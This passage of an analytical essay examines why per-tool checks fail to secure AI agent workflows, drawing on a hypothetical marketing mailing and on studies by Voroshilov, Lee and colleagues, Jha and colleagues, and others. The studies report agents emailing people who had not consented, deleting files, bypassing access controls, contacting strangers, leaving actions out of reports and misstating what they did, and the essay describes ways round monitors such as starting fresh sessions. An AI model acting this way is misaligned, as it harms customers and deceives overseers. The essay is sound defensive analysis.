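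1. Louie and Dewey each send Hughie a message, which fills both buffers.
2. Each tries to send another message and has to wait.
3. Hughie reads the secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer, and if it is 1, from Dewey's.
4. The program whose buffer now has room sends its waiting message and moves on. Louie then writes a 0 to a public output, or Dewey writes a 1.
5. That program signals to Hughie that it has finished, and Hughie reads the next bit.

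The public output is an exact copy of the secret input, even though no program sent the secret to another. The secret determined which program had to wait, and that determined the output. The separate analyses were correct about messages but did not count waiting as an input. A review of the firm's message tool has a similar gap if it covers what the tool sends but ignores how the agent chose the recipients and the time.

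*Secure composition of systems and policies* (Datta, Jia and Wing) reports that attackers have exploited interactions between components in web browsers, network protocols and application software. Tools for checking programs can miss leaks that arise from such interactions. Several practical tools enforce a condition that ignores information leaked by whether a program makes progress. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two programs can each meet this condition and still be insecure when they run side by side.

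### Properties that survive composition

One remedy is to require each component to meet a stricter security property. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. If every system in a connected collection has this property, the whole collection has it too. Stricter properties can also exclude harmless systems. One example, from UC Davis, is strong noninterference, which still holds when systems are combined. It allows a secret output only in response to a secret input, so it rejects a program that copies public data into a secret file, although this reveals nothing to the public.

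Security also depends on how the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output returns to it, even indirectly. They also gave a method for preserving noninterference when there is feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several security properties and found that most of them survive when one system simply feeds the next, but that feedback often breaks them. An AI agent's workflow involves feedback because each tool's result shapes the next call. These theorems concern secrecy in precisely specified systems, so they do not predict how often agents will fail, but they give no reason to expect an agent to inherit the security of its tools.

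McLean also explains why the usual methods for combining proofs do not readily apply to secrecy. Those methods deal with properties of a single run of a system. "The program never sends more than one offer a month" is such a property, because a complete record of one run shows whether it held. Noninterference is a property of the set of all possible runs. Suppose any public output of a system can occur alongside any secret input, so that the output reveals nothing. If we remove every run except those in which the public output repeats the previous secret input, the output now reveals that input, because the other runs can no longer happen. Yet each remaining run was also possible in the secure system.

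The mailing involves both kinds of property. One run is enough to judge the consent rule, because a log that includes customers' consent shows whether any message went to someone who had not agreed. Whether the opening hours influenced the schedule depends on whether the agent would have chosen different times in another run with different hours on file. A match across all 8,000 send times is hard to explain by chance, but an agent that used the hours for only a few customers would be much harder to catch.

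Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning for properties of a single run. They prove that each component behaves correctly under certain assumptions about its surroundings, then show that the other components satisfy those assumptions. *Insights into Composability from Lablet Research* presents a version for security, which adds a condition that every attacker of a certain class must obey and that the system can enforce. In its example, the protocol that protects web connections, each party sends secrets only under specific keys and no attacker can forge a signature. Together, these facts are meant to establish that the parties are who they claim to be.

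The consent rule fits this pattern, with the agent in the attacker's place. The message tool never sends an offer to a customer whose record shows no consent. If the agent also cannot alter the consent records and has no other way to send email, the rule holds for every sequence of calls, including those the deployer never thought of. Ordinary permissions can enforce both conditions.

The rule on opening hours is harder to divide among the tools. Neither the scheduler nor the message tool receives information about whether the agent chose a time at random or from the customer's reading habits. The proof would need a guarantee that the agent does not use the hours to schedule offers, and nobody can guarantee that for a language model that has read them. The firm could instead have one agent send visit notices and another send offers, and give the hours only to the first, as long as they cannot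 reach the second.

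## Could stricter checks on each tool close the gap?

An engineer could object that the constructed mailing proves very little about workflows, because the fault lies in a badly written message tool. A competent one would look up each customer's consent before sending an offer. The proof about stateless checks does not rule out this fix, since a message tool can be built to consult the customer database.

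The engineer is right about consent. If the message tool reads the customer's record and blocks offers to anyone who has not ticked the box, it stops 6,000 of the 8,000 messages, whether the agent was careless or following an attacker's instructions. If it checks the record at the time of sending, it also stops offers to customers who objected after the agent scheduled the messages.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies fixed checks that run when an agent calls a tool, using a benchmark that scores the final state of the data. These checks could increase both safety and the number of tasks completed, because a blocked call cannot silently corrupt records that the rest of the task depends on.

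But the call contains only a customer number and a template name, so the lookup already uses information from outside it. The consent comes from a record of what the customer did on the sign-up form and afterwards. The tool also needs to distinguish offers from other messages. If the agent uses approved templates, a sales manager can label each one once. If the agent writes its own text, a person or a program has to judge whether it is promotional.

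*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A gate with a memory can reliably enforce "after the user revokes access, send nothing further". Enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is less certain, because it relies on a fallible judge to recognise personal information. Recognising an offer also takes judgement. The FTC's test, for example, depends on what a reasonable reader would expect from a subject line.

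### The 2,000 messages that remain

After the lookup, 2,000 offers still go out, each to someone who ticked the box, at the hour when that person usually reads email. These people agreed to receive offers, but not to have their reading habits used to schedule them. The firm could record a separate consent for each purpose and have the tool check the purpose of each call against those consents. That works for the content of a message, since the template's label gives its purpose.

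Stricter checks on the messaging tool do not work for the timing of a message, because the call does not show whether the agent picked the hour at random or took it from the `usual_open_hour` column. The agent could declare where the hour came from, but the check would then rely on the agent it is meant to check. Otherwise, the tool needs an independent record of what the agent read before it chose the time, which is a record of the workflow and not just of one call.

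If the tool had a copy of the hours when customers usually open their email, it could also look for a pattern. Suppose offers may go out in any of 16 waking hours. A random schedule would match a customer's usual hour one time in 16, so five matches in a row would happen by chance about one time in a million (1/16⁵). A tool that kept a record of its last five messages could therefore halt the mailing almost at once. It would also halt an ordinary batch sent at 20:00 to people who mostly read their email then. An agent that used the hours for only one customer in ten would usually avoid a run of five. It would still produce about 310 matches among 2,000 messages, against the 125 expected by chance, but the firm would find this out only after sending them.

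A simpler repair is to have the message tool, not the agent, pick a random time for every offer. The tool would need neither memory nor the opening hours, which makes this the engineer's strongest argument. But the agent could then no longer delay an offer for a good reason, such as a customer's request to hear from the firm after a holiday. The firm would also think of this repair only after someone had considered the database and the scheduler together.

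### Counting contacts across tools and teams

Suppose the firm allows four marketing contacts per customer per month. The fifth request to the message tool can be identical to the fourth, so the tool has to keep a count to enforce the limit. If the firm also uses separate tools for texts and phone calls, all three need to share one count. Otherwise, each tool could stay within the limit while a customer receives 12 contacts.

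Amazon's policy software shows how to give a check such a memory. Its policy language, Cedar, always returns the same decision for the same request. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to earlier calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the software looks up the history of events, adds the result to the request as an extra field, and then passes the request to Cedar for a decision. Cedar still evaluates one request at a time, but the request now includes a summary of earlier events. A message tool that reads "offers sent this month" from the customer database works in much the same way.

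Whether the count is useful depends on how much history it covers. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that in Amazon's product, the history covers a single session, which is a group of calls under an identifier that the caller supplies. Each new session starts from zero, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. The firm could not write its monthly limit as such a condition, and a second mailing a week later would not be counted with the first. A count in the customer database would work better.

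A spending limit can also fail when an agent makes several calls at once. In an example that InfoQ reports, an agent with a total limit of $5,000 requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. A limit on messages per customer also needs to count requests if several agents write to the same customers at once.

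A common count also requires teams to cooperate, which American banks have found difficult. Under a rule the FCC adopted in 2024, a customer who replied "stop" to one type of message would have stopped all the bank's calls and texts, including those on unrelated matters such as fraud alerts, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' association publication. The association said banks would have to do substantial work to connect business units with separate calling systems. Banks asked for another year to make a "stop" sent to one unit apply to all the others, according to an FCC order of April 2025.

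The banks had a commercial interest in continuing to call, but the FCC accepted their argument and postponed the rule. In January 2026 it postponed the rule again, to the end of January 2027, but then changed its approach. According to Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, callers have been allowed since 25 November 2026 to treat an opt-out from an informational message as applying only to that category of message. The units therefore need less coordination, but a lookup must now distinguish a customer who refused payment reminders from one who refused fraud alerts.

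Checks on earlier activity can still be written as code in a message tool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with enough custom code, a rule can check a limited stretch of history. The message tool is also a good place for the check, since everything sent to the customer passes through it. But a check that depends on the agent's earlier queries, or on what other teams have sent, is a check on the workflow, even if it runs inside one tool. Someone has to supply the information it needs and keep that information correct, and the owner of the message tool usually cannot do that alone.

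### Execution monitors

Computer scientists studied rules of this kind long before AI agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. The monitor checks each step before the other program takes it and stops the program if the step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

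A monitor can therefore enforce only rules that one can judge from a single run. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may undo it, because the monitor cannot wait to find out. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, one for before the first file read and one for after it. Adapted to the firm, it might look like this:

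```
State 1: opening hours not yet read (start here)
  query that returns usual_open_hour   →  allow, go to state 2
  any other call                       →  allow

State 2: opening hours read
  call that schedules or sends offer   →  refuse
  any other call                       →  allow
```

This monitor would allow the first of the agent's 16 queries, switch to state 2, allow the other 15, and then refuse all 8,000 scheduling calls. It stores only one fact, but without that fact it could not distinguish these calls from permitted ones.

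It would also refuse an offer at a random time if the agent had read the hours earlier for some other reason. Schneider traces this fault to McLean's point about secrecy: a single run cannot show whether the hours influenced the schedule, so no monitor can enforce a rule that forbids exactly that influence. Monitors meant to prevent such flows enforce a stricter rule, which also stops some harmless runs.

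Schneider also recommends, where possible, writing each rule so that all the events it refers to occur at one component. Only that component then has to be trusted to enforce the rule, and the parts of the system need to communicate less. This explains why the engineer's objection works much better for consent than for the opening hours. Every offer passes through the message tool, which can read the consent record at that moment. The rule on opening hours refers to one event at the database and another at the scheduler, so a monitor inside either tool would miss one of the two events.

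Some guarantees about individual programs fail when the programs are connected, but when several monitors supervise the same system, it obeys all their rules. The firm can therefore add a rule on opening hours without weakening its rule on consent. However, if each monitor receives only one tool's calls, adding more monitors can't enforce a rule that depends on how two tools are used together.

The monitor must also cover every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep within a system. In the firm's case, a support-ticket tool might email the customer whenever someone adds a comment. An agent with access to it could paste the renewal offer into 8,000 comments, and a rule that covers only `send_message` would not apply. The monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor's memory either. If the agent can choose its session identifier, it can erase the history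 by starting a new session.

### The Chinese Wall

Some professions had rules that depend on a person's history before software enforced them. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one for financial analysts that had the force of law in the United Kingdom. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitors. The model groups files by company and competing companies into classes.

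A new analyst may open any file. Once the analyst opens Oil Company A's files, Bank A's files remain available, but Oil Company B's do not. A colleague who started with Oil Company B is instead barred from Oil Company A's files. The two may have had the same job and the same permissions on their first day, yet the same request is later allowed for one and refused for the other. The computer therefore has to keep a record of which files each analyst has opened.

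A fixed list of permissions cannot replace that table without taking away analysts' free choice. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. To grant access to the colleague's files safely, the manager must know which competitors' files the analyst has already opened, and the permissions do not record this.

The table also has to keep a single history for each person across all programs. If the computer kept a separate history for each program, an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. Amazon's session histories would have a similar weakness if an employee could read the opening hours in one session and schedule offers in the next.

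Keeping a separate history for each person is not enough either, because people can pass information to each other. In Brewer and Nash's example, one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore bar analysts from writing to one company's files while they can read another company's confidential information.

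The firm would need a similar rule if it gave visit notices and offers to separate agents. The agent for visits could write "best reached after 21:00" in a customer's notes, and the agent for offers could read the notes and schedule offers for after 21:00 without querying the opening hours.

### A policy on the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules. Before an agent takes a step, each policy computes

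π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The inputs are

- A, the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and risk class;
- P, the path so far, meaning every completed step with its input and output;
- s\*, the proposed action, including its arguments but not its result, which does not exist yet;
- Σ, the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts that this agent's own path does not contain, such as what other agents have accessed.

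A policy must give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. The software rarely has to reread the whole path to apply a policy. For the rule on opening hours, it can keep a single yes-or-no value and update it after each step, as the two-state monitor does.

Access control fits this form as a special case. It returns 0 if the agent may use that type of tool and 1 if it may not, and it ignores the path and the organisation's state. In its simplest form it ignores the arguments too. The firm's checks and repairs differ in the inputs they use:

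| Check | Agent | Path so far | Proposed call | Organisation's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the message tool | Yes | No | Tool only | No |
| The arguments fit the schema | No | No | Yes | No |
| The customer consented to offers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| At most four marketing contacts a month, on all channels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No offers after reading opening hours | No | Yes | Yes | No |

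Kaptein and colleagues do not count prompts as policies. An instruction such as "respect customers' consent" changes the model's input and makes improper paths less likely, but it does not block them. If the instruction cuts the share of runs that ignore consent from 20% to 1%, a firm that runs 300 mailings a year should still expect three improper ones. The instruction is worth having because it prevents 57 others, but the firm cannot rely on it to promise customers that every mailing will respect their consent.

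Kaptein and colleagues also write that only run-time evaluation can enforce a policy that depends on earlier steps. This is too strong, because the firm can prevent the misuse in advance by keeping the opening hours from the agent that sends offers. The firm needs run-time evaluation if it wants one agent both to use the hours for visits and to send offers.

Combining probabilities from several policies raises further difficulties. Kaptein and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each policy is *not* violated and subtract the product from 1. This gives the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same doubt about whether a message is an offer, the true chance is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75. Small risks also add up quickly. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined probability of 0.64, which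 could block a call that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues list this build-up among their open problems.

The paper reports no experiment, so it is better read as a precise description of what a policy needs than as evidence that such policies work. Kaptein and Khan give their affiliation as Kyvvu, which sells this kind of software, and the paper uses Kyvvu's product as an illustration. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet compared them with actual violations, so they are not the probabilities the formula requires. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) reports that Kyvvu raised €1 million in August 2026 and already has customers in Dutch finance, insurance and healthcare. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent measurements of how much harm the product prevents and how much useful work it blocks, though it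 does not affect the logic of the definition.

In *SARC*, a related framework, Besanson (2026) notes that if a rule overlooks some kind of harm, the firm audits its system against the wrong specification. Better probabilities would not fix this. For example, if the firm's contact limit covers emails and texts but not phone calls, an agent could call someone any number of times and still be logged as compliant.

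### How far a better tool can go

A better message tool would fix most of the problems in the hypothetical mailing. It would check consent when it sends each message, choose random times for offers itself, and check a shared count of customer contacts. The firm should build this tool whatever else it does. The consent check and random timing don't require a record of the agent's earlier calls, but the shared count works only if every team that contacts customers uses it.

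The message tool still could not determine what the agent had done with the data before the call. Even if every offer went out at a random time, the opening hours could influence who received a discount or whom the call centre rang first. They had already influenced who received the offer, since the agent wrote only to customers with an hour on file and left out 500 people who had asked for offers. No check inside the message tool would detect this omission, because the agent never called the tool for those people.

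## Do agents do this when nobody attacks them?

The constructed mailing example assumes that an agent would write to people who had not agreed to be contacted, even though nobody attacked it or told it to ignore consent. Some agents do this in experiments. How often they do it depends on the model, where the deployer has written the rule, and whether the agent can finish its task without breaking the rule.

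The experiment closest to the mailing comes from a single-author paper, *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026). It simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month, and 415 invented contact records. The agent had six tools, which let it search the contacts, look up one portfolio or several, list and open documents, and send email. The emails went to a log, so nobody received them.

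The agent's job was to send quarterly performance updates. Recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors (a legal category for wealthy or experienced investors) and have consented to direct marketing. In the main version of the data, only 14 of the 415 people qualified. In Hong Kong, using personal data for direct marketing without consent is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

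### A manager who wants a bigger number

Voroshilov compared two system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. The first stated the task and its three conditions in one sentence. The second stated only that the agent helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov argues, without survey data, that small firms usually deploy agents with the second kind of prompt, because their rules are unwritten and known only to a compliance officer. In both versions, the agent could look up consent and investor status in the contact records.

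In the main runs, a simulated manager replied each time the agent reported that it had finished. The manager complained in the first reply that there were fewer recipients than expected, asked in the third for "a serious number by end of day", and asked in the sixth for one more try. The manager never named a group to add, lifted a condition or gave permission. If the agent asked whether to include a particular group, the manager left the decision to the agent.

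| Conditions in the system prompt | Manager's messages | Runs | Runs with an ineligible list | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated | One | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated | Three | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Stated | Six | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Not stated | Six | 15 | 15 | 13 |

The last two rows differ only in the system prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap as wide as 4 against 13 would arise by chance about once in 400 experiments. The rise from two runs to four after three more messages could easily be chance. The paper's abstract compares the 13 with "two of fifteen", but that figure comes from the runs with three messages. The fairer comparison is with the four, because both it and the 13 come from runs with six messages.

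The breaches also differed in size. When the prompt stated the conditions, the runs that went wrong emailed 31 people, 17 more than were eligible. When it did not, the largest run emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible. That run was an outlier. The next two largest emailed 115 and 72 people, and the other ten breaching runs emailed at most 72 each.

According to the abstract, 94 per cent of the people contacted had not demonstrably consented, but in the paper's breakdown the figure is about 60 per cent. Of the 220 recipients, 14 were eligible, 131 had no demonstrable consent, and 75 were ineligible for other reasons, which could include being a former client or a retail investor. The 94 per cent is the share who were ineligible for any reason. The difference matters because the prison sentence applies to marketing without consent.

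Voroshilov did not test the vague prompt without pressure, so a deployer cannot learn from the experiment how often an agent goes wrong when nobody has stated the rule and nobody complains about the result. In the constructed example, the sales employee asks only once for more responses, which is much milder pressure than six complaints.

### Assembling a list and acting on it

In all 30 runs with six messages, the agent dropped at least one of the conditions when it searched for contacts. Voroshilov calls this query drift, and calls emailing people who are out of scope action drift. When the prompt stated the conditions, the wider searches returned up to 213 ineligible people, but in 11 of 15 runs the agent emailed none of them. A deployer who checked only sent emails would miss the query drift in those 11 runs.

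A wider search can be reasonable. The invented firm kept poor records, and 22 of them mentioned the person's professional status only in free-text notes. An agent checking for overlooked eligible clients has to look at incomplete records, and a careful employee might do the same. But once the list exists, the firm needs only one more decision to send an unlawful mailing. Voroshilov leaves open whether including someone's details in a marketing selection already counts as using their data under Hong Kong law.

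The agent often argued with the manager. Voroshilov collected 108 passages from 30 runs in which the agent refused to stretch the conditions, for instance because "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". In one run, it excluded three people whose consent had no date and named Hong Kong's privacy law, although the prompt mentioned no law. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but it did so much less reliably when nobody had told it whom the updates were for.

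Each email gave the right return, compared it with the right benchmark and closed politely, so a compliance officer reading it would have had no reason to object. The fault was in the choice of recipients, and finding it required comparing the people the agent had emailed with the people it was allowed to email.

Two other faults were easier to trace, and Voroshilov counted them separately. In some runs, the agent put up to 50 addresses in a field that every recipient could see, which revealed the firm's clients to one another. A message tool that accepts one address per email would prevent this. Some people also had duplicate records with conflicting consent or investor status. Even without pressure, this affected one to five recipients per run, and no control on the agent can fix it.

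### Which condition the agent dropped

When Voroshilov ran the experiment on a version of the data in which fewer people had a record of consent, the agent dropped a different condition.

| Version of the data | Eligible people | If the agent ignores investor status | If the agent ignores consent | What the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14 | 94 | 140 | Investor status |
| Fewer consents | 8 | 19 | 140 | Consent, in all 15 runs |

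Voroshilov concludes that the agent gives up "whichever constraint is cheapest in candidate volume" and that legal weight plays no part. The figures do not fit this account. If "cheapest" means the constraint that adds the most people when dropped, the agent should have ignored consent both times. If it means the one that adds the fewest, the agent should have ignored investor status both times.

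Another explanation fits both rows. The agent may have respected consent as long as ignoring investor status gave it a much longer list, and disregarded consent only when ignoring investor status would have added just 11 people. If so, the law may have had some influence on its choice after all. Two datasets are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show that the same agent can break different rules at two firms because their records differ. A test that finds no violations on one firm's data is therefore weak evidence that the agent will follow the rules at another.

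### What the four controls did

Voroshilov then added four controls to the runs with the vague prompt and six messages:

- **Purpose** repeats the approved task and its conditions to the agent at every turn.
- **Permission** makes the contact search refuse any query that leaves out a condition.
- **Proof** logs the authorised and the actual scope of each step.
- **Persistence** checks each email against the approved audience just before it goes out.

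| Controls in place | Runs with a wider search | Emails blocked per run | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | – | 13 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| All except Permission | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Proof and Persistence only | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 | 0 of 15 |

With all four controls in place, the agent still emailed all 14 eligible people in 13 of the 15 runs. In one of the remaining two it searched too narrowly, and in the other it left out three people whose consent had no date.

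Without Permission, the agent retrieved wider lists in 11 runs but never tried to email anyone ineligible on them, so the check before sending had nothing to block. Reminding the agent of its task at every turn was apparently enough to prevent such emails. When the same conditions were stated only once, in the system prompt, there were four breaches in 15 runs. Repetition may therefore help, although a difference between four and zero would arise about one time in ten even if repetition had no effect.

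With only the log and the check before sending, the agent repeatedly tried to email ineligible people and the software blocked each attempt. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, and in two of them the agent emailed no one. A deployer who relies on this check alone may get an agent that is safe but wastes money and sometimes fails at its task.

The experiment only partly supports Voroshilov's claim that each control is sufficient by itself. Permission never ran alone, though it would probably have worked, since an agent cannot easily email people whose records it cannot retrieve. Proof keeps a record but does not affect what the agent does. Only Persistence had to stop improper emails without help from Purpose or Permission, and it stopped all of them.

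Persistence works much like the repaired message tool that looks up a customer's consent before sending. The experiment therefore supports the engineer's view that a better tool can catch a bad choice of recipients. It does not test the harder part of the constructed mailing, timing messages to people's habits, because the agent had no scheduling tool and no data on when people read their email.

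### One author and one model

Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance, designed the controls, wrote the manager's messages and scored the results alone. Nearly all the runs, including every run that tested the controls, used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. Two more used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and both hit the 40-step limit before finishing. By then, one had emailed 28 ineligible people and the other was planning to widen its search.

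In an early version of the simulation, a widened search returned the 50 most compliant records first, so the agent could not reach ineligible people however it searched. Voroshilov found this error by looking for ways the software might be protecting the agent, and discarded 45 runs. The data, code and logs are public, so other researchers can check the rest.

The paper's subtitle claims that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether agents comply. Its experiment used essentially one model, so it cannot show that the choice of model matters little, and larger studies show that it matters a great deal.

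### Where the deployer writes the rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace tasks that an agent cannot complete without breaking a rule. In some tasks, the agent must message people outside the organisation, but some contacts are marked "do not contact" or the text still needs approval. The researchers put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task referred to. The best an agent could do was complete part of the task, stop and report back.

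Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it was in the document. For messages to outsiders, the rates were 11.9% and 28.9%. The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In a further set of runs, the software also told the agents to keep going until they had finished. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations in those runs, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted.

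A consent policy in a staff handbook therefore protects customers less than the same sentence in the user's request, even if the agent reads the handbook. The size of the difference depends on the model. When instructed to keep going, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of document rules and 15.5% of rules that the user had stated, while Zhipu's GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of document rules and none of the user's. gpt-oss-120b broke the document rule on messages to outsiders in 25 of 28 runs, and GLM 5.3 broke it in none. Moving the rule from the handbook into the request would therefore help a firm that uses gpt-oss-120b a great deal but make little difference to one that uses GLM 5.3.

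Agents also overstep unstated limits when nobody pressures them, a case Voroshilov did not test. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless programming tasks, such as tidying a folder. In one run, the agent deleted everything in the folder, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. When the researchers removed the passage stating what Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was allowed to touch, the share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

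The software around the model made a large difference too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The product with the lowest rates, OpenHands, asks the user before it continues.

A model may not follow a rule stated in its prompt, and one extra sentence can make it less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up 12 models as purchasing assistants. The system prompt contained a legal rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to suppliers with an environmental certificate, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said only that the law "requires" this, ten of the models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 34% of trials.

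Across all the conditions Okamoto and colleagues compared, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. The assistants only recommended a supplier in a chat and did not place orders, so these rates may not apply to agents with tools.

Quoting the law seems to help less than naming the condition. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 innocent-looking requests, generated from 60 human-written ones. The requests cover data protection, consumer protection, copyright, competition, discrimination and scientific misconduct. An agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and its score depends on the arguments in its first tool calls.

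The share of lawful trials ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap of 17.2 points, although the paper's text gives 27.4. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the smallest of the three Qwen models scored higher than the other two. Adding the relevant articles of EU law to the system prompt barely changed the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way.

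One possible reason is that Voroshilov's sentence named conditions that match fields in the database, while an agent given a statute has to work out what the statute means for a particular argument. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The rates in EU-Agent-Bench could make the models appear worse than they are. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every trial in which the model did not call the necessary tool, which would include trials where it declined to act because the request looked unlawful. In the worst category, only about 30% of trials remained.

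### Impossible targets and ordinary errors

Voroshilov's manager wanted a number that could not be reached with 14 eligible clients. Agents face similar pressure in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests them in simulated economies where a target rises every ten periods. In one economy, the cost target eventually implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of eight models paid the illegal wage. In matching runs with a fixed target, wages never fell below the minimum.

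The violations began at the step where the target could no longer be met lawfully, with no gradual build-up beforehand. This may explain why three extra messages made so little difference in Voroshilov's experiment. The manager's target was impossible to meet lawfully from the first complaint, and further complaints did not change that.

An agent can come under this kind of pressure without a manager, because deployers often tell agents to continue until the task is done. Lee and colleagues compared runs without such instructions to runs with them, in which the software also sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Violations of document rules rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules stated by the user rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. Half of the added violations came before the software first sent the agent back to work, so the opening instructions were enough to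 cause those.

An everyday technical fault can also stop an agent from completing a task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated a missing file, a denied permission, a dead link or a site that limits requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent took at least one action the researchers rated medium or high severity, such as opening unrelated private files, bypassing an access control or contacting strangers. Agents left about half of these actions out of their reports to the user.

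The errors clearly triggered this behavior. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found one action of medium severity and none of high severity. But the 65% rate comes from runs that the researchers obstructed on purpose, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. A language model graded the runs. It agreed well with human experts, but a second model that graded a sample disagreed with it in 18% of cases about whether a run contained any such action.

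### Permitted steps that add up

Many of these violations are a single bad call. In EU-Agent-Bench, the illegal part is an argument to the call, which a strict enough check could reject. In one run by Lee and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. A publishing tool that checked for approval would have prevented this. Such results are good evidence that agents break rules when nobody attacks them, but weaker evidence that permitted calls combine into harm.

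One run from *Agent Meltdowns* is closer to the constructed mailing. A user asked for an analysis of a dataset on a public website, but the site kept rejecting the agent's requests because it sent too many. While searching for another copy, the agent came across the site owner's résumé and used the email address on it to ask the owner for the data. The agent had reached the résumé through a proxy service, which was arguably improper. But reading a résumé and sending an email are both ordinary steps, and together they produced a message that neither the owner nor the user had asked for.

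The email tool was simulated, so the owner never received the message. In the GPT-5 runs, Jha and colleagues counted 192 cases in which an agent contacted, or prepared to contact, a third party without authorisation.

The clearest evidence on combinations of permitted actions comes from Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*. They simulated a firm in which one customer contacted five service departments in turn. An agent in each department was allowed to pay compensation up to its own limit, and the firm also capped the total for each customer. The agents could look up the cap and the earlier payments. In 47 of 60 runs, they made payments that were individually permitted but together exceeded the cap.

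All ten models in the test exceeded the cap in at least two of six runs, and five exceeded it in every run. When the researchers put more weight on performance targets, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often. The hypothetical firm's monthly limit on marketing contacts can fail in the same way. Ma and colleagues divided the work among several agents, while the firm's mailing is sent by one, but in both cases the total can exceed the cap even though each step is within its own limit.

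### Do newer models behave better?

None of these studies tests the newest commercial models with a customer database and a consent rule. The nearest evidence is about cheating, meaning exploiting a loophole to appear to have completed a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

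Jha and colleagues found signs of the opposite trend. Five of their 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more frequent with each more capable OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In a small trial of Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained at least one unsafe action, and these actions were more frequent when the agent was told to persist until it reached its goal.

Both sets of results can be right. An agent that responds to a dead link by searching for the owner's email address is trying hard to do the real task, so it might never cheat in Gray Swan's sense and still contact people who did not want to hear from it. A firm choosing a model for customer messages should therefore not treat a low cheating rate as a sign that the model will respect consent.

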